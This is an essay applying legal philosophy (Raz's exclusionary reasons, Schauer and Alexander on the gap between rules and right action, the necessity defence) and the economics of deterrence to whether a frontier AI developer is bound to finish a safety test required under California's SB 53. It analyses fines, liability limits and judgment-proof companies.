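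Under Raz's theory, the company may also reach its own verdict about the test, but it may not act on that verdict. Its engineers can argue that the test is useless, and its lobbyists can ask the legislature to change the law. The company doesn't need a noble motive for complying, either. Heuer points out that you may not break a promise for an excluded reason, but there is nothing wrong with keeping it for one. A company that finishes its test because careful developers attract customers has done everything the rule requires.

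A rule excludes some reasons and also adds a first-order reason to do what it requires. Raz calls the combination a *protected reason*. The added reason is *content-independent* because it comes from the rule's requirement, not from the merits of the act. If the framework had required ten days or twenty, the company would have had the same kind of reason to test for that long. Moore (2023) says in *Requiem for a Concept* that the force of a content-independent reason depends on how much authority its source has.

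Moore also explains why Raz didn't count threats as exclusionary. A threat gives you a new reason to act, but you may still weigh it against everything else. If the threat of a $1 million fine is all a rule provides, a developer may weigh that fine against the sales forecast, as Holmes's bad man would. A rule with real authority excludes the sales forecast from the decision.

### What a rule leaves open

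An exclusionary reason excludes only some of the reasons against complying, and Raz calls this range its *scope*. In Heuer's example, your promise to meet a friend for lunch excludes being a bit tired and a neighbour's invitation to a delicious brunch as reasons not to go. You still weigh reasons outside the scope in the ordinary way, so an elderly relative's urgent need for help can defeat the promise.

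The testing rule almost certainly requires developers to disregard the commercial advantage of launching first, since a rule that allowed exceptions for commercial pressure would be useless when it was most needed. It probably also requires them to disregard the engineers' general feeling that the test is a poor use of their time. But a fire in the testing lab or a court order to hand over the computers is a good reason to stop the test, and the rule doesn't require anybody to ignore either.

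It is harder to tell whether SB 53 excludes the reason that a model could protect hospitals whose software criminals are attacking this week, because the statute doesn't list the reasons it excludes. The company could ask which reasons the lawmakers weighed when writing it. They surely thought about competition and the general benefits of new models, but they may not have considered an emergency like this one.

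Scholars disagree about how to draw such lines. Moreso (2024), in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, admires Raz's theory but questions how much the law excludes, both for citizens and for the judges who apply it. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* goes further and argues that a weighty enough reason can defeat a legitimate directive even if the reason falls within the directive's scope. If that is right, the company needs to know only whether the hospital emergency is serious enough to defeat the rule, whether or not it falls within the rule's scope. A court asks roughly the same question when someone pleads necessity.

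### Raz's three theses

The discussion so far describes what a rule does if it has authority. Raz explained where authority comes from in three theses, which he illustrated with two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute.

According to the *dependence thesis*, the arbitrator should base her decision on reasons that already apply to the two parties, such as what their contract requires, rather than on what suits her.

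Under the *pre-emption thesis*, which Himma quotes from Raz in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, the arbitrator's decision "should replace some of" the parties' other reasons, not simply be added to them. If the losing party weighed the decision against the contract, they would be counting the contract twice, because the arbitrator has already taken it into account. They would also be restarting the argument she was supposed to end.

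Under the *normal justification thesis*, a person normally has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to you by accepting their directives than by following your own judgement.

These theses imply that you should sometimes follow a directive that is mistaken. Suppose a company faces 100 decisions about whether to end a test early. It would get 80 right by using its own judgement and 90 by following the rule. The company and the rule disagree in 20 cases, and the rule is right in 15 of those. If the company follows the rule only when it agrees with it, it is following its own judgement every time and gets 80 right. To get 90 right, it has to follow the rule in all 20 disagreements, including the five in which the rule is wrong.

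The reasons that matter for this calculation are those that apply to the company, whether or not it cares about them. Raz rejected the view that moral considerations are reasons only for people who adopt them. A company that cares only about profit still has a reason not to help someone make a pathogen, so a rule can have authority over it by making it act on that reason more reliably.

The two-week test differs from the arbitrator's decision in that the company chose the two weeks itself. Raz's theory can accommodate this because, as Perry notes, the more dependable judge might be yourself at an earlier time. SB 53 in effect gives the company's January judgement authority over its judgement in launch week. The company couldn't easily have done this alone. Moore argues that people can't bind themselves just by making a decision, and that even a vow or a "pinky swear" to yourself only shows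 how determined you are. The statute lets other people hold the company to its resolution.

### When the company knows more than the regulator

Expertise is the most familiar basis for authority, and the one on which frontier AI law looks weakest. *Raz and His Critics* (Craig, 2009) draws on a distinction between being *an* authority on a subject, as a doctor is, and being *in* authority, as a police officer is. Most people who are an authority on a new model work for its developer, not for the state, whose officials are in authority.

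In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. By the same reasoning, a developer's biosecurity team might have nothing to learn from a legislature about how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. Under the normal justification thesis, the testing rule's authority would then have to rest on something other than expertise.

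The company's advantage may not extend to deciding which incidents to report. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from every frontier developer the statute covers, so it may notice a pattern that no single company could see. A developer that considers an incident too minor to report is judging from its own records alone. It may know its model better than anyone and still be a poor judge of whether the report would be useful. The reporting duty can therefore have authority over the developer even if the testing duty doesn't.

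Another ground for authority is that a government can sometimes help people do what they have reason to do but can't manage alone. Raz's examples include coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas, such as the one that tempts both developers to launch early. A developer's knowledge of its own model doesn't make its rival wait. This ground can therefore support the law's authority even over a company with greater expertise, but only if the law makes the rival likely to wait.

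Mian (2002), in *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons*, doubts that coordination needs exclusionary reasons. He sees no good reason to prefer Raz's account to a simpler one based on salience, in which a law coordinates people by making one solution stand out. Drivers who see everyone else keeping to the left already have an excellent first-order reason to do the same. The salience account works well for driving but less well for the two developers, because each still does better by launching early even when it expects the other to wait.

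Correcting biased judgement seems to be the ground for deference that best suits a well-informed developer. Ann may understand investments well, but she should still decline the offer because she is in no state to assess it. Perry's list of grounds for deference includes the other person being less likely to be swayed by irrelevant considerations. In launch week, a company may know its model in detail and still read an ambiguous test result as harmless, because that reading lets it launch on schedule. The legislators did not have an imminent launch to sway their judgement, and neither did the company's own staff in January.

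This argument gets stronger as more money depends on the decision, so it applies best to the companies that are hardest to deter with a fine. But it assumes that commercial pressure distorts a company's decisions more often than a fixed two-week period is the wrong choice. Raz's theory explains why this matters, but whether it's true is a factual question the theory can't settle, and the answer may differ between companies.

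Raz concluded that governments have only piecemeal authority, which varies from person to person and for most people covers less than governments claim. The testing rule could have authority over a developer whose chief executive routinely overrules its safety team, but little over one whose safety team can stop a launch without the chief executive's permission and has done so. This is possible even though both are subject to the same statute and a court could fine either. Both developers might still have good reason to accept the state's judgement about which incidents to report.

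The testing rule has the least authority over the trimmed-down version of last month's model. The company already knows what the tests would show, so the state has no relevant expertise to add, and there is little ambiguity that could let bias distort the company's judgement. The rule might still have authority if skipping even pointless tests would make rivals doubt that the company completes the important ones.

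Someone also has to work out which situation the company is in. Mian observes that if an authority knows far more than its subject, the subject may be unable to tell whether following the authority helps, even if it does. Developers have roughly the opposite problem. They have plenty of information, but a company that claims to be too expert to need the rule is relying on the judgement the rule is supposed to correct. A safety team with no stake in the launch could make that claim more credibly than the chief executive.

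### Is exclusion just weight?

Many of Raz's critics would agree that people should sometimes follow rules they think are wrong, but they doubt that exclusionary reasons explain why. Mian argues that examples of strong exclusion are extremely difficult to find, and that anything weaker looks the same as weight. Hardly anyone thinks the company should finish its test if thousands of people would die as a result. So perhaps the rule is simply a heavy reason that a heavier one can outweigh.

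Raz can reply that saving thousands of lives is outside the scope of the rule. This works as long as the scope depends on the kind of reason and not on its size. For example, the rule could exclude commercial gains of any size but never threats to life. But if the company has to ask how many lives are at stake before it knows whether the rule excludes them, Mian seems to be right, and the company is still weighing reasons.

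Although Himma lists Perry with Mian as someone who recasts exclusion as a matter of weight, Perry calls Raz's analysis of authority "essentially sound" and mainly wants to generalise it. He thinks there are second-order reasons to treat a reason as heavier or lighter than it seems, and that exclusion is the special case of giving it no weight. For instance, a company that knows it tends to overrate arguments for launching might discount them all by half. Raz considered this kind of partial deference and rejected it, because he thought that if the authority is the better judge, you will do better by deferring to it completely.

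Perry's other proposal is to defer until you are confident enough that the authority has made a mistake. Similarly, judges reviewing an expert tribunal's decision often let it stand even though they think it is wrong, provided it is reasonable. It makes sense to require less confidence if the authority's judgement is only slightly better than yours and somewhat erratic.

In the earlier example, suppose the company is certain that the rule is wrong in four of the 20 disagreements, and overrides it only in those four. If the company is right in three of them, it gets 92 decisions right instead of 90. If it is right in only one, it gets 88. Perry's strategy therefore depends on whether the company's certainty is a good sign that it is right, and in launch week it may not be.

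Raz left open whether authorities lose their power to bind when they make *clear* mistakes. A clear mistake needn't be large. If you add up thirty numbers, of which exactly one is a fraction, and get a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if only slightly, whereas a total that is out by thousands may look fine until someone repeats the sum. If the trimmed model is plainly a copy of last month's with a few parts removed, testing it again may be a clear mistake in this sense. But if the engineers think the test measures the wrong thing, they would have to redo much of the reasoning behind the framework to show it, which is the work the rule was meant to spare them.

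According to Himma's summary, Noam Gur accepts that exclusionary reasons are coherent but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. A company persuaded by Gur could give the rule great respect, but it would have to keep considering the hospital patients and couldn't dismiss them because the rule covers the case.

*In defense of exclusionary reasons* offers a reply that doesn't rely on Raz's explanation. We often want a choice to have a particular character that it can have only if it rests on a limited set of reasons. For example, if the head of safety approves a model partly because the sales forecast is good, she hasn't really given a safety sign-off, even if the forecast is accurate and the company badly needs the money. The forecast is excluded from her decision, whether or not other reasons outweigh it. This defends exclusion within the safety team's role, but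 the chief executive, whose job includes both safety and sales, could still ask why the same restriction applies to the whole company.

### Do the excluded reasons still count?

Moore, who debated exclusionary reasons with Raz in the 1980s, distinguishes three possible meanings of "excluding" a reason. It could mean that you shouldn't be motivated by the reason, that the reason no longer counts towards what is right, or that you shouldn't spend time thinking about it. Raz always said he meant the first.

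Moore objects that lawmakers don't usually care about motives. California wants the company to finish the test, whatever its motive. Heuer's point about promises answers part of this objection. The rule restricts the company's motives only when it is deciding to break the rule, so a company that complies can have any motive. But this leaves a puzzle about a company that breaks the rule. If it launches early for a reason outside the rule's scope, it has respected the exclusion, but if it launches early for money, it hasn't, even though outsiders would see the same launch in both cases.

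Moore thinks most people have the second meaning in mind and believe that a rule or promise stops some reasons from counting at all. He thinks they are mistaken, because a valid reason always counts for something. In his view, moral duties seem to exclude the benefits of breaking them only because they usually outweigh those benefits, which prevail only above some threshold. Raz once suggested to him that this is like a dam. Someone standing in front of it sees no water until the level passes the top, but all the water behind it has been raising the level. If Moore is right, the danger to the hospitals counts in favour of launching from the beginning, and the company has to judge whether it is great enough to pass the threshold.

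Raz never fully gave up his view, but in his last paper on the subject, from 2021, he took no position on whether exclusionary reasons best explain pre-emption. This does not undermine the normal justification thesis. If following the rule leads a company to the right decision more often, that is still a good argument for following it.

Himma argues that exclusionary reasons are coherent but never needed. Ann can simply weigh the reasons for and against making a decision while she is exhausted. Jeremy can treat the order as a very heavy reason that only something like gross injustice would outweigh. Both reach the same conclusions as they do on Raz's account, with one fewer step. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* allows exclusion a narrow role at most and relies mainly on ordinary moral reasons that outweigh or disable one another.

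For a developer, much depends on which reasons are weighed. Himma thinks moral reasons against doing wrong always outweigh self-interested ones, so a company with a moral duty to finish the test shouldn't launch early for any amount of money, the same result as exclusion would give. But he also holds that a legal requirement is mandatory only if a sanction backs it, and that it need not create any moral reason to comply. If a requirement has little moral support of its own, as might be true of the last week of testing the trimmed model, the company is left comparing the fine with the sales it expects from launching early.

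The two accounts also suggest different ways of running the launch meeting. A company that follows Raz would keep the sales forecast out of the decision about the test, while one that follows Himma could consider the forecast and trust itself to weigh it correctly, which is harder when the rival launches on Friday. Moore's third meaning of exclusion supports keeping the forecast out without relying on the rest of Raz's theory, since people who expect to judge badly under pressure have a good reason not to reopen a decision they made in January.

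## Why a good rule can give its subject good reason to break it

Raz's argument supports following a rule that is right more often than the company is, even on the occasions when the rule is wrong. But the rule is still wrong on those occasions, and a company that correctly spots one has good reason to launch on Friday. The legislature can have equally good reason not to let it. Schauer and Alexander both thought that no legal system can escape this conflict.

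### Rules that cover too much and too little

A state that wants only responsible people to drive might set the minimum age at 16. The limit is *over-inclusive* because it keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road, and *under-inclusive* because it lets some reckless 40-year-olds drive. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer regards such mismatches as normal because every rule generalises. He calls a generalisation *entrenched* when people apply it even where it fails to serve its purpose, as when an officer stops a 15-year-old who is driving well. If officers ignored the limit whenever a teenager seemed competent, the limit would be only a rule of thumb.

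The two-week test is over-inclusive because it covers the trimmed-down model, which doesn't need it, and under-inclusive because it would miss a dangerous ability that appears only in the third week of testing.

A company could treat the testing rule as a rule of thumb, or it could follow the rule without asking whether it suits the case. Schauer also describes a middle course, *rule-sensitive particularism*, in which one does whatever is best in each case but counts the value of having the rule as one consideration. Such a company would ask whether skipping its test would encourage rivals to skip theirs. If the benefits of launching still outweighed the reasons against it, the company would launch.

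Schauer thinks that entrenchment often settles who gets to decide. American police generally need a court order for electronic surveillance, except in some listed emergencies. An officer may reasonably conclude that listening in on one dangerous suspect without an order would do good and no harm. Schauer is still reluctant to let her do it, because she would be adding an exception to a rule that her job is to apply. SB 53 gives developers more freedom than this, since they can revise their own frameworks as long as they do so publicly. A company that quietly skips a test its framework requires is in effect revising the framework without disclosing the change.

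Schauer then assumes, for the sake of argument, that people should always do what they think best after weighing everything, including the value of rules. It doesn't follow that the designer of a system should leave them free to do so. If she expects them to make more mistakes when they choose for themselves, she has a moral responsibility to prevent those mistakes. She can therefore be right to impose a rule on people who would be wrong to submit to it, which Schauer calls the *asymmetry of authority*.

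### The gap

Alexander argues in *The Gap*, a short 1991 reply to Schauer, that there can always be a gap between what people have reason to do, all things considered, and what they have reason to make their rules require. Alexander calls this gap the heart of the problem of law. Even an ideal rule may lack an exception for cases in which people ought to break it, because they would misuse the exception too often.

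Alexander traces the gap to the fallibility of both lawmakers and the people they govern. Lawmakers will write some rules badly, but reopening a rule every time someone found a flaw would be worse, so their decisions need some finality. The people they govern make mistakes when they apply moral principles directly, and may do better with blunt rules that are easy to follow and monitor. Alexander adds that the need for finality is an example of the need for blunt rules, since "the lawmaker's decision stands" is a blunt rule worth having.

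Alexander gives two reasons to trust people to write rules even if they are too fallible to judge particular cases. Rule-makers may have more expertise, or they may be deciding in better conditions, as the company's staff were in January.

This can happen even when the law is well drafted. In *The Unruliness of Rules*, a review of a book on the subject by Alexander and Emily Sherwin, Alces (2003) finds the same thought in Aristotle. Laws have to be written in general terms that don't always fit the matters they cover, and Aristotle attributed the resulting errors to the subject matter, not to the law or the lawgiver.

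A legislature could try to avoid the gap by telling developers to release models only when it is right to do so. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, a memoir of his work with Schauer, explains that this would fail because too many people would sincerely but wrongly believe they were doing the right thing. Legislatures therefore write more precise laws, and some people who break them will be morally innocent but legally guilty, a gap he calls "ineliminable".

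### A hundred needless tests

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a developer judges a required test needless 100 times and skips it each time. It is right 90 times, and each of those skipped tests brings 1 unit of total benefit to everyone affected, including the company. It is wrong the other 10 times, and each of those mistakes does 20 units of harm because a dangerous model is released.

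If the developer skips all 100 tests, the gains come to 90 and the losses to 200, which leaves everyone 110 units worse off. The best rule for this developer therefore requires the test every time, even when it feels sure. Yet breaking the rule would have turned out better on 90 of the 100 occasions.

Suppose another developer is right 99 times out of 100. Skipping every test does 99 units of good and 20 of harm, so the world is 79 units better off and the developer has good reason to disobey. The same is true of any developer that is right more than 20 times in 21, or just over 95% of the time. A legislature that had to write one rule for both developers should still require the test, because without it the 90% developer would do 110 units of harm and the 99% developer only 79 units of good.

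Both developers feel confident on all 100 occasions, so neither can tell from its confidence which of the two it is. A developer could find out by obeying the rule, writing down what it expects before each test and comparing that with the result. A developer that skips its tests doesn't collect this evidence, and may discover its mistakes only when a model hurts someone.

Even an obedient developer would be slow to learn how accurate its predictions are. A developer that is right 90% of the time still has a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. It would have to be right 29 times in a row before the chance of such a streak fell below 5%. Even then, the streak would only suggest that its accuracy is above 90%, when it needs to be above 95%. Few companies run that many comparable tests, and a good record with last year's models may be a poor guide to how well a developer can predict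 a model with new abilities. A regulator would have the same difficulty and less information.

The answer also depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does. If each one did 200 units of harm instead of 20, even the developer that is right 99 times would do more harm than good, by 101 units. Hardly any developer could be accurate enough for its confidence alone to justify skipping tests that guard against catastrophe.

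But some cases are easier than others. Perhaps 30 of the 90% developer's cases involve trimmed-down copies of models that have already passed, and it is never wrong about those. It could skip those 30 tests and do 30 units of good. A legislature could write an exception for trimmed models, but it would have to trust developers to say which models qualify, including developers in a hurry to launch.

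### Attempts to close it

Schauer thinks American law often works by presumption, so that officials follow a rule unless they have an especially strong reason not to. He calls this *presumptive positivism*. Alexander replies that a presumption narrows the gap between what the rule requires and what the balance of reasons supports, but doesn't close it. Suppose the company may skip a test only if the benefits exceed the harms, including the damage to the rule, by more than 5 units. If the benefits exceed the harms by 3, the company must finish the test under the presumption, even though the balance of reasons favors launching.

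In his response, *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, Schauer (1991) denies that he was trying to close the gap, which he agrees is "essentially unbridgeable". He defends presumptions because people tend to undervalue rules. For instance, someone who expects to break a rule in secret may decide that she is setting nobody a bad example. A presumption of fixed weight stops her from making that calculation, which she is likely to get wrong. The presumption could be so heavy that only horrors like those behind the Nuremberg trials would overcome it.

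Schauer's critic Margaret Radin worried that people would override a presumption just when the moral stakes were highest, leaving rules to govern only the trivial cases. Schauer largely agrees, but points out that stronger rewards and punishments would make people follow the rule in weightier cases too. Radin's worry applies to a developer that thinks lives depend on an early release, because it has the most pressing reason to override the rule and might do the most damage if it is wrong.

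Rule-sensitive particularism looks more promising, because under it the company takes the rule's value seriously. Alexander accepts that it is a sensible way to decide, but no legislature could put it in a statute. A law that read "finish the test unless it would be better not to, bearing in mind the value of this law" would leave everything to the company's judgement, and the 90% developer would again lose 110 units. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, observes that the approach might work if everyone knew everything and never reasoned badly.

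Alexander doubts that the company's promise to test settles the matter. On one view he discusses, a promise can create a moral reason only where morality was previously indifferent, except that breaking it may harm people who relied on it. You can't acquire a duty to steal a dime, for instance, by promising enough people that you will. He also notes that even if the law were a moral reason to comply, it would close the gap only if it outweighed all competing reasons.

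Sherwin tests a subtler version of the idea, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman holds that it can be rational to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, if the habit of doing so serves you well in the long run. A company that resolved in January to finish every test could then finish this one without asking whether it should. Sherwin thinks this works only if the company ignores its evidence. She compares it to the Victorian philosopher W.K. Clifford's story about a shipowner who stifled his doubts about an old ship and sent it to sea, where it sank. She argues that rational belief requires people to respond to new evidence that bears on what they are about to do.

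The comparison isn't exact, since the shipowner suppressed evidence of danger and the company would be suppressing evidence of safety, which may do much less harm. But Sherwin is right that unreflective obedience is hard to sustain in the company's case. A safety team is employed to study the evidence about a model, so it can hardly avoid forming a view on whether the remaining tests are useful. And Bratman's theory no longer implies that it's rational for an agent to carry out her intention once she concludes that she shouldn't.

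Leo Katz and Alvaro Sandroni (2018) are more hopeful. In *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, they offer "unexpected grounds" for thinking that the gap might yet close. One of the problems they discuss is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a fortune if at midnight you sincerely intend to drink a mild poison the next day. You needn't drink it to keep the money. But if you know that you will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, it is hard to see how you can intend tonight to drink it.

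The company is in a similar position. In January it benefits from intending to finish every test, because that intention earns the trust of customers and officials. By launch week it already has their trust. Perhaps the only way to form such an intention is to become a company that keeps its word, in which case keeping it may be rational. But the company's customers can't tell what it really intends, as the billionaire can in the puzzle. If a company can earn the same trust by pretending, the puzzle gives it no reason to be sincere.

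### Punishing people who were right

If the company can't be persuaded to obey, the state can punish every breach, including the justified ones. Schauer notes that American courts do something similar when they exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, even if the search turned out for the best. He expects this approach to work if anyone carries it out, but thinks people would find that very hard. Akerlof (2015), in *Anger and Enforcement*, builds an economic model of this reluctance. In the model, angry observers do much of the enforcing, and they excuse a breach if a reasonable person would have done the same in that position.

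An attorney general who learned that a company had skipped its test, saved a hospital and harmed nobody would be under great pressure to take no action. Alexander adds that she faces a gap of her own, since the law may be right to require her to punish every breach and she may still be right to make an exception. Her superiors may then be right to punish her for making it.

Hurd (1992), in *Justifiably Punishing the Justified*, describes the problem as a clash between three principles: people who act justifiably shouldn't be punished, law should be general and coherent, and an elected legislature should make policy while courts apply it. If a court excuses the company because it was right to launch, the judge adds an exception that the legislature left out. If the court fines the company, it punishes someone who did nothing wrong. Hurd concludes that if the principles are incompatible, at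 least one must be given up.

Schauer suggests punishing only breaches that turn out to have been mistakes, but punishing those extremely severely. A company would then break the rule only if it was very sure it was right to. Alexander objects that too many people would wrongly feel sure and break the rule anyway. Punishing people for honest mistakes would also feel unfair, and officials might be reluctant to do that too. The state AI laws couldn't support Schauer's scheme because they cap fines at a few million dollars.

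Another approach is to tell officials and subjects different things, which the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen called *acoustic separation*. Lawmakers would tell developers that they must always finish their tests, but quietly tell judges to spare those who had a good reason not to. Alexander and Sherwin argue in *The deceptive nature of rules* that ordinary rules already involve something similar. A rule works best when people believe it is right in every case it covers. Lawmakers know that it isn't and hope people won't notice, so Alexander and Sherwin say, using the word loosely, that rule-makers "lie".

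This might work on drivers at an empty junction, but it is unlikely to work on a frontier developer, whose lawyers read the court decisions as well as the statute. The developer also wrote the two-week rule itself, so it knows that two weeks was a rough estimate.

If penalties were automatic, no official could waive them. A late registration in Illinois, for example, could trigger the daily fine without anyone deciding whether the developer deserved it. This could work for a missed deadline, but someone has to judge whether a company has completed a safety test properly. An automatic fine would also still penalize a company that was right to launch, making it more expensive to break the rule without showing that the company should have obeyed it.

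Matthew Franck, replying to a later version of Alexander's argument, thinks the gap is starker in theory than in practice. He argues that most people obey most laws, that serious clashes between law and conscience are rare, and that several partial remedies together may narrow the gap a good deal. He also questions whether acting on a conviction is enough to make someone not deserve punishment. He seems right about most testing rules, which rarely require a company to do anything worse than wait. But there are only a few frontier developers, and one wrongful breach by any of them could do far more harm than a large number of minor offences by ordinary people.

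### Pleading that the breach averted something worse

Criminal law has a partial answer in the defence of *necessity*, also called "lesser evils" or "choice of evils". Alexander quotes the version in the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American legislatures. It justifies conduct that someone believes is necessary to avoid a harm, provided that the harm is greater than the one the law aims to prevent, no other legal provision deals with the specific situation, and the legislature did not plainly intend to rule the justification out. Alexander notes that Schauer's scheme is similar but would excuse a justified breach even where the legislature had clearly ruled the justification out.

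The defence is also relevant to Raz's view that law claims to replace its subjects' contrary reasons. Ehrenberg (2013), in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption*, agrees with Raz that people who accept the law's authority treat its directives as replacing those reasons, but denies that the law claims this. He points out that someone can claim that a glass contains water without claiming that it contains hydrogen and oxygen. Similarly, the law can claim authority without claiming everything that authority turns out to involve.

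Ehrenberg's main argument rests on the fact that courts sometimes accept a necessity defence of a kind nobody has raised before. Suppose you take a fire extinguisher from a shop to save someone trapped next door. You weighed your own reasons against the law of theft and acted on them, and the court rules that you were entitled to. Ehrenberg concludes that the law can't have claimed to exclude those reasons.

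Raz answers that necessity is one of the law's own exceptions, and that the law keeps the right to define them. Ehrenberg replies that when a court accepts a justification for the first time, the exception didn't exist when the person acted, so she had to rely on her own judgement. A defender of Raz could also say that a rule excludes only the reasons lawmakers were meant to consider. Ehrenberg counters with *State v. Warshow*, a 1979 Vermont case about protesters who trespassed at a nuclear power plant. One judge thought they couldn't plead necessity, because the legislature had already weighed the risks of nuclear power against its benefits. The majority still considered the defence before rejecting it.

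*Warshow* is weaker evidence than the fire extinguisher example, since a court may hear an argument only to dismiss it. The argument also applies only to legal systems that allow the necessity defence, as Ehrenberg says, but one such system is enough to refute a claim about all law. Its practical effect is modest, because someone who pleads necessity has to break the rule first and learn later whether a court agrees.

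Suppose the company launches on Friday because its model can find the flaws that criminals are exploiting in hospital software. It would have trouble pleading necessity under SB 53. The Code's necessity defence applies to crimes, but SB 53's fines are civil penalties, so the company would first have to persuade a court that a similar defence was available.

If the company managed that, it would then have to show that the harm to the hospitals outweighed the kind of catastrophe the test guards against. A court might compare the likely harms instead of the worst ones, but the company could hardly say how likely a catastrophe was, because it had skipped the test that would have helped it find out. The state could argue that the company had a lawful alternative, since it could have amended its framework. The state could also argue that the legislature didn't want to excuse good-faith failures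 to test, because it excused good-faith statements but not those failures. The company would reply that this doesn't make the legislature's purpose plain.

The Illinois defence that Ehrenberg quotes also requires the accused to be blameless in bringing about the situation. A company whose earlier model had helped the criminals find the flaws might be denied the defence for that reason alone.

A developer that launches early to keep customers away from a less careful rival has a weaker case. The harm it hopes to avoid is distant and depends on what other people do. Like the protesters in Vermont, it would also be asking a court to reweigh risks that the legislature had already weighed.

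Even in the hospital case, the company would have to explain why it needed a general release. It could have given the model only to the hospitals' security teams until the test was finished. A limited release might still have broken its framework, and the company would have had to give up its Friday launch, but it would have been much easier to defend as necessary.

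## Penalties, liability and insurance

A company that launches on Friday with no defence risks a penalty, which Holmes's bad man would weigh against the gain from going first. Economists have studied this comparison since the 1960s, and their work shows how large a penalty has to be to deter a launch and which companies no fine can deter.

### When breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money for something else. Offenders don't need unusual motives in this model, only different costs and benefits from other people. Becker values an offence by its expected utility, which averages how well off the offender would be with and without a conviction:

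Expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the offender's income from the offence, including any satisfaction it brings, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the punishment converted into money. The utility function U gives the value the offender places on each level of income.

For a company that values every dollar equally, U(Y) is simply Y, and the expression reduces to Y − pf. Let G be the gain from the breach, meaning Y minus what the company would have earned by complying, and let F be the fine. A breach can also cost the company money that no regulator collects, such as the business of customers who leave or damages owed to people the model injures. Let L be the expected total of these other losses. Complying then pays when

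G < pF + L

Suppose that skipping the rest of the two-week test would gain the company $80 million, leaving aside any other losses. California's penalty provision, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, caps the fine at $1 million and lets only the Attorney General sue for it. Even if the company were certain to be caught (p = 1) and paid the maximum, it would come out $79 million ahead. Better detection therefore couldn't make a single breach unprofitable unless the company also faced other losses of more than $79 million.

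An earlier version of the bill capped the penalty at $10 million, and a California Assembly committee analysis lists that cap among the provisions that amendments weakened. Even a $10 million penalty would have left the company $70 million ahead.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Skipping the test would lose that company money on average if the probability of the fine exceeded 80/600, or about 13%. If the company expected the Commission to impose only half the maximum, the threshold would be about 27%. For a company with a turnover below about $2.7 billion, 3% is less than the $80 million saved by skipping the test, so even a certain fine at that rate would not deter this breach.

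Under Becker's model, a government can also save money on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. If offenders are neutral about risk, this deters them just as well. It saves money because catching offenders takes police and court time, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. A regulator that caught one skipped test in ten could deter this company with a fine of just over $800 million, but California's cap rules out that approach.

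### Counting violations

Because the state ceilings apply to each violation, the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. A company that skips its test and then misleads the public about it has committed at least two. An attorney general might also try to count each of the eleven missing days, or each omitted evaluation, as a separate violation. If one investigation uncovers n violations with the same ceiling, the company does better by complying when G < pnF + L.

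The table shows how many violations it would take for penalties to match a gain of $80 million if the company paid the maximum for each. For New York and Illinois, it assumes that every violation after the first counts as a later violation, even within a single case.

| Maximum fine | Violations needed if the company is sure to be caught | Violations needed if the chance is one in five |
|---|---|---|
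| California: $1 million each | 80 | 400 |
| California before the amendment: $10 million each | 8 | 40 |
| New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million each | 28 | 134 |
| EU, for a turnover of $20 billion: $600 million | 1 | 1 |

Even if each day counted as a separate violation, the penalty would be $11 million in California and $31 million in New York, so the breach would still be profitable. Penalties for repeated violations would add little deterrence, because a company that skips the test for five models also collects the gain five times.

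### Companies that expect to win everything or go bankrupt

The formula assumes that the company will still exist when the fine is due, and that each extra dollar matters to it as much as the one before. Both assumptions may be false for some developers.

A start-up might expect the leading AI company to be worth $300 billion and all the others to fail. If it thinks that launching on Friday will raise its chance of leading from 10% to 12%, those two percentage points are worth $6 billion to it. It would pay a fine only if it won, because otherwise it would be bankrupt. A $600 million fine would therefore have an expected cost of only $72 million (12% of $600 million), even if the start-up were sure to be caught.

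To deter this start-up, the state would need a fine of more than $50 billion if it caught every offender, or $250 billion if it caught one in five. The larger fine would take most of the prize. The start-up might reasonably doubt that a government would destroy the country's most successful AI company over a skipped test.

Real developers are less extreme, but the example isn't far-fetched. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, about 75 times its revenue for the previous year. They were paying for a market that mostly didn't exist yet. Several heads of AI companies have also described advanced AI as deciding humanity's future. Trout suspects that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case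 of a major accident.

### Harm that a company can't pay for

A company can be fined for a breach even if nobody is hurt. It is liable for damages only if it causes harm, but those damages can be far larger than any fine in the state AI laws. Those laws give victims no new right to sue. National Law Review (2026) notes that Illinois leaves enforcement entirely to its Attorney General, and California does the same except when a company retaliates against a whistleblower. Someone injured by a model would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence or product liability.

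Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when damages exceed what the injurer owns. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since they would lose everything either way. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely. So a judgment-proof party may take up activities it shouldn't, and may also carry them out carelessly.

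Suppose a developer has $6 billion in assets and a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm. A full test costs $5 million and cuts that chance to 1 in 2,000. The test is well worth doing because it reduces the expected harm by $25 million. But even if the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, it can lose at most $6 billion, so the test reduces its expected loss by only $3 million and it won't run the test.

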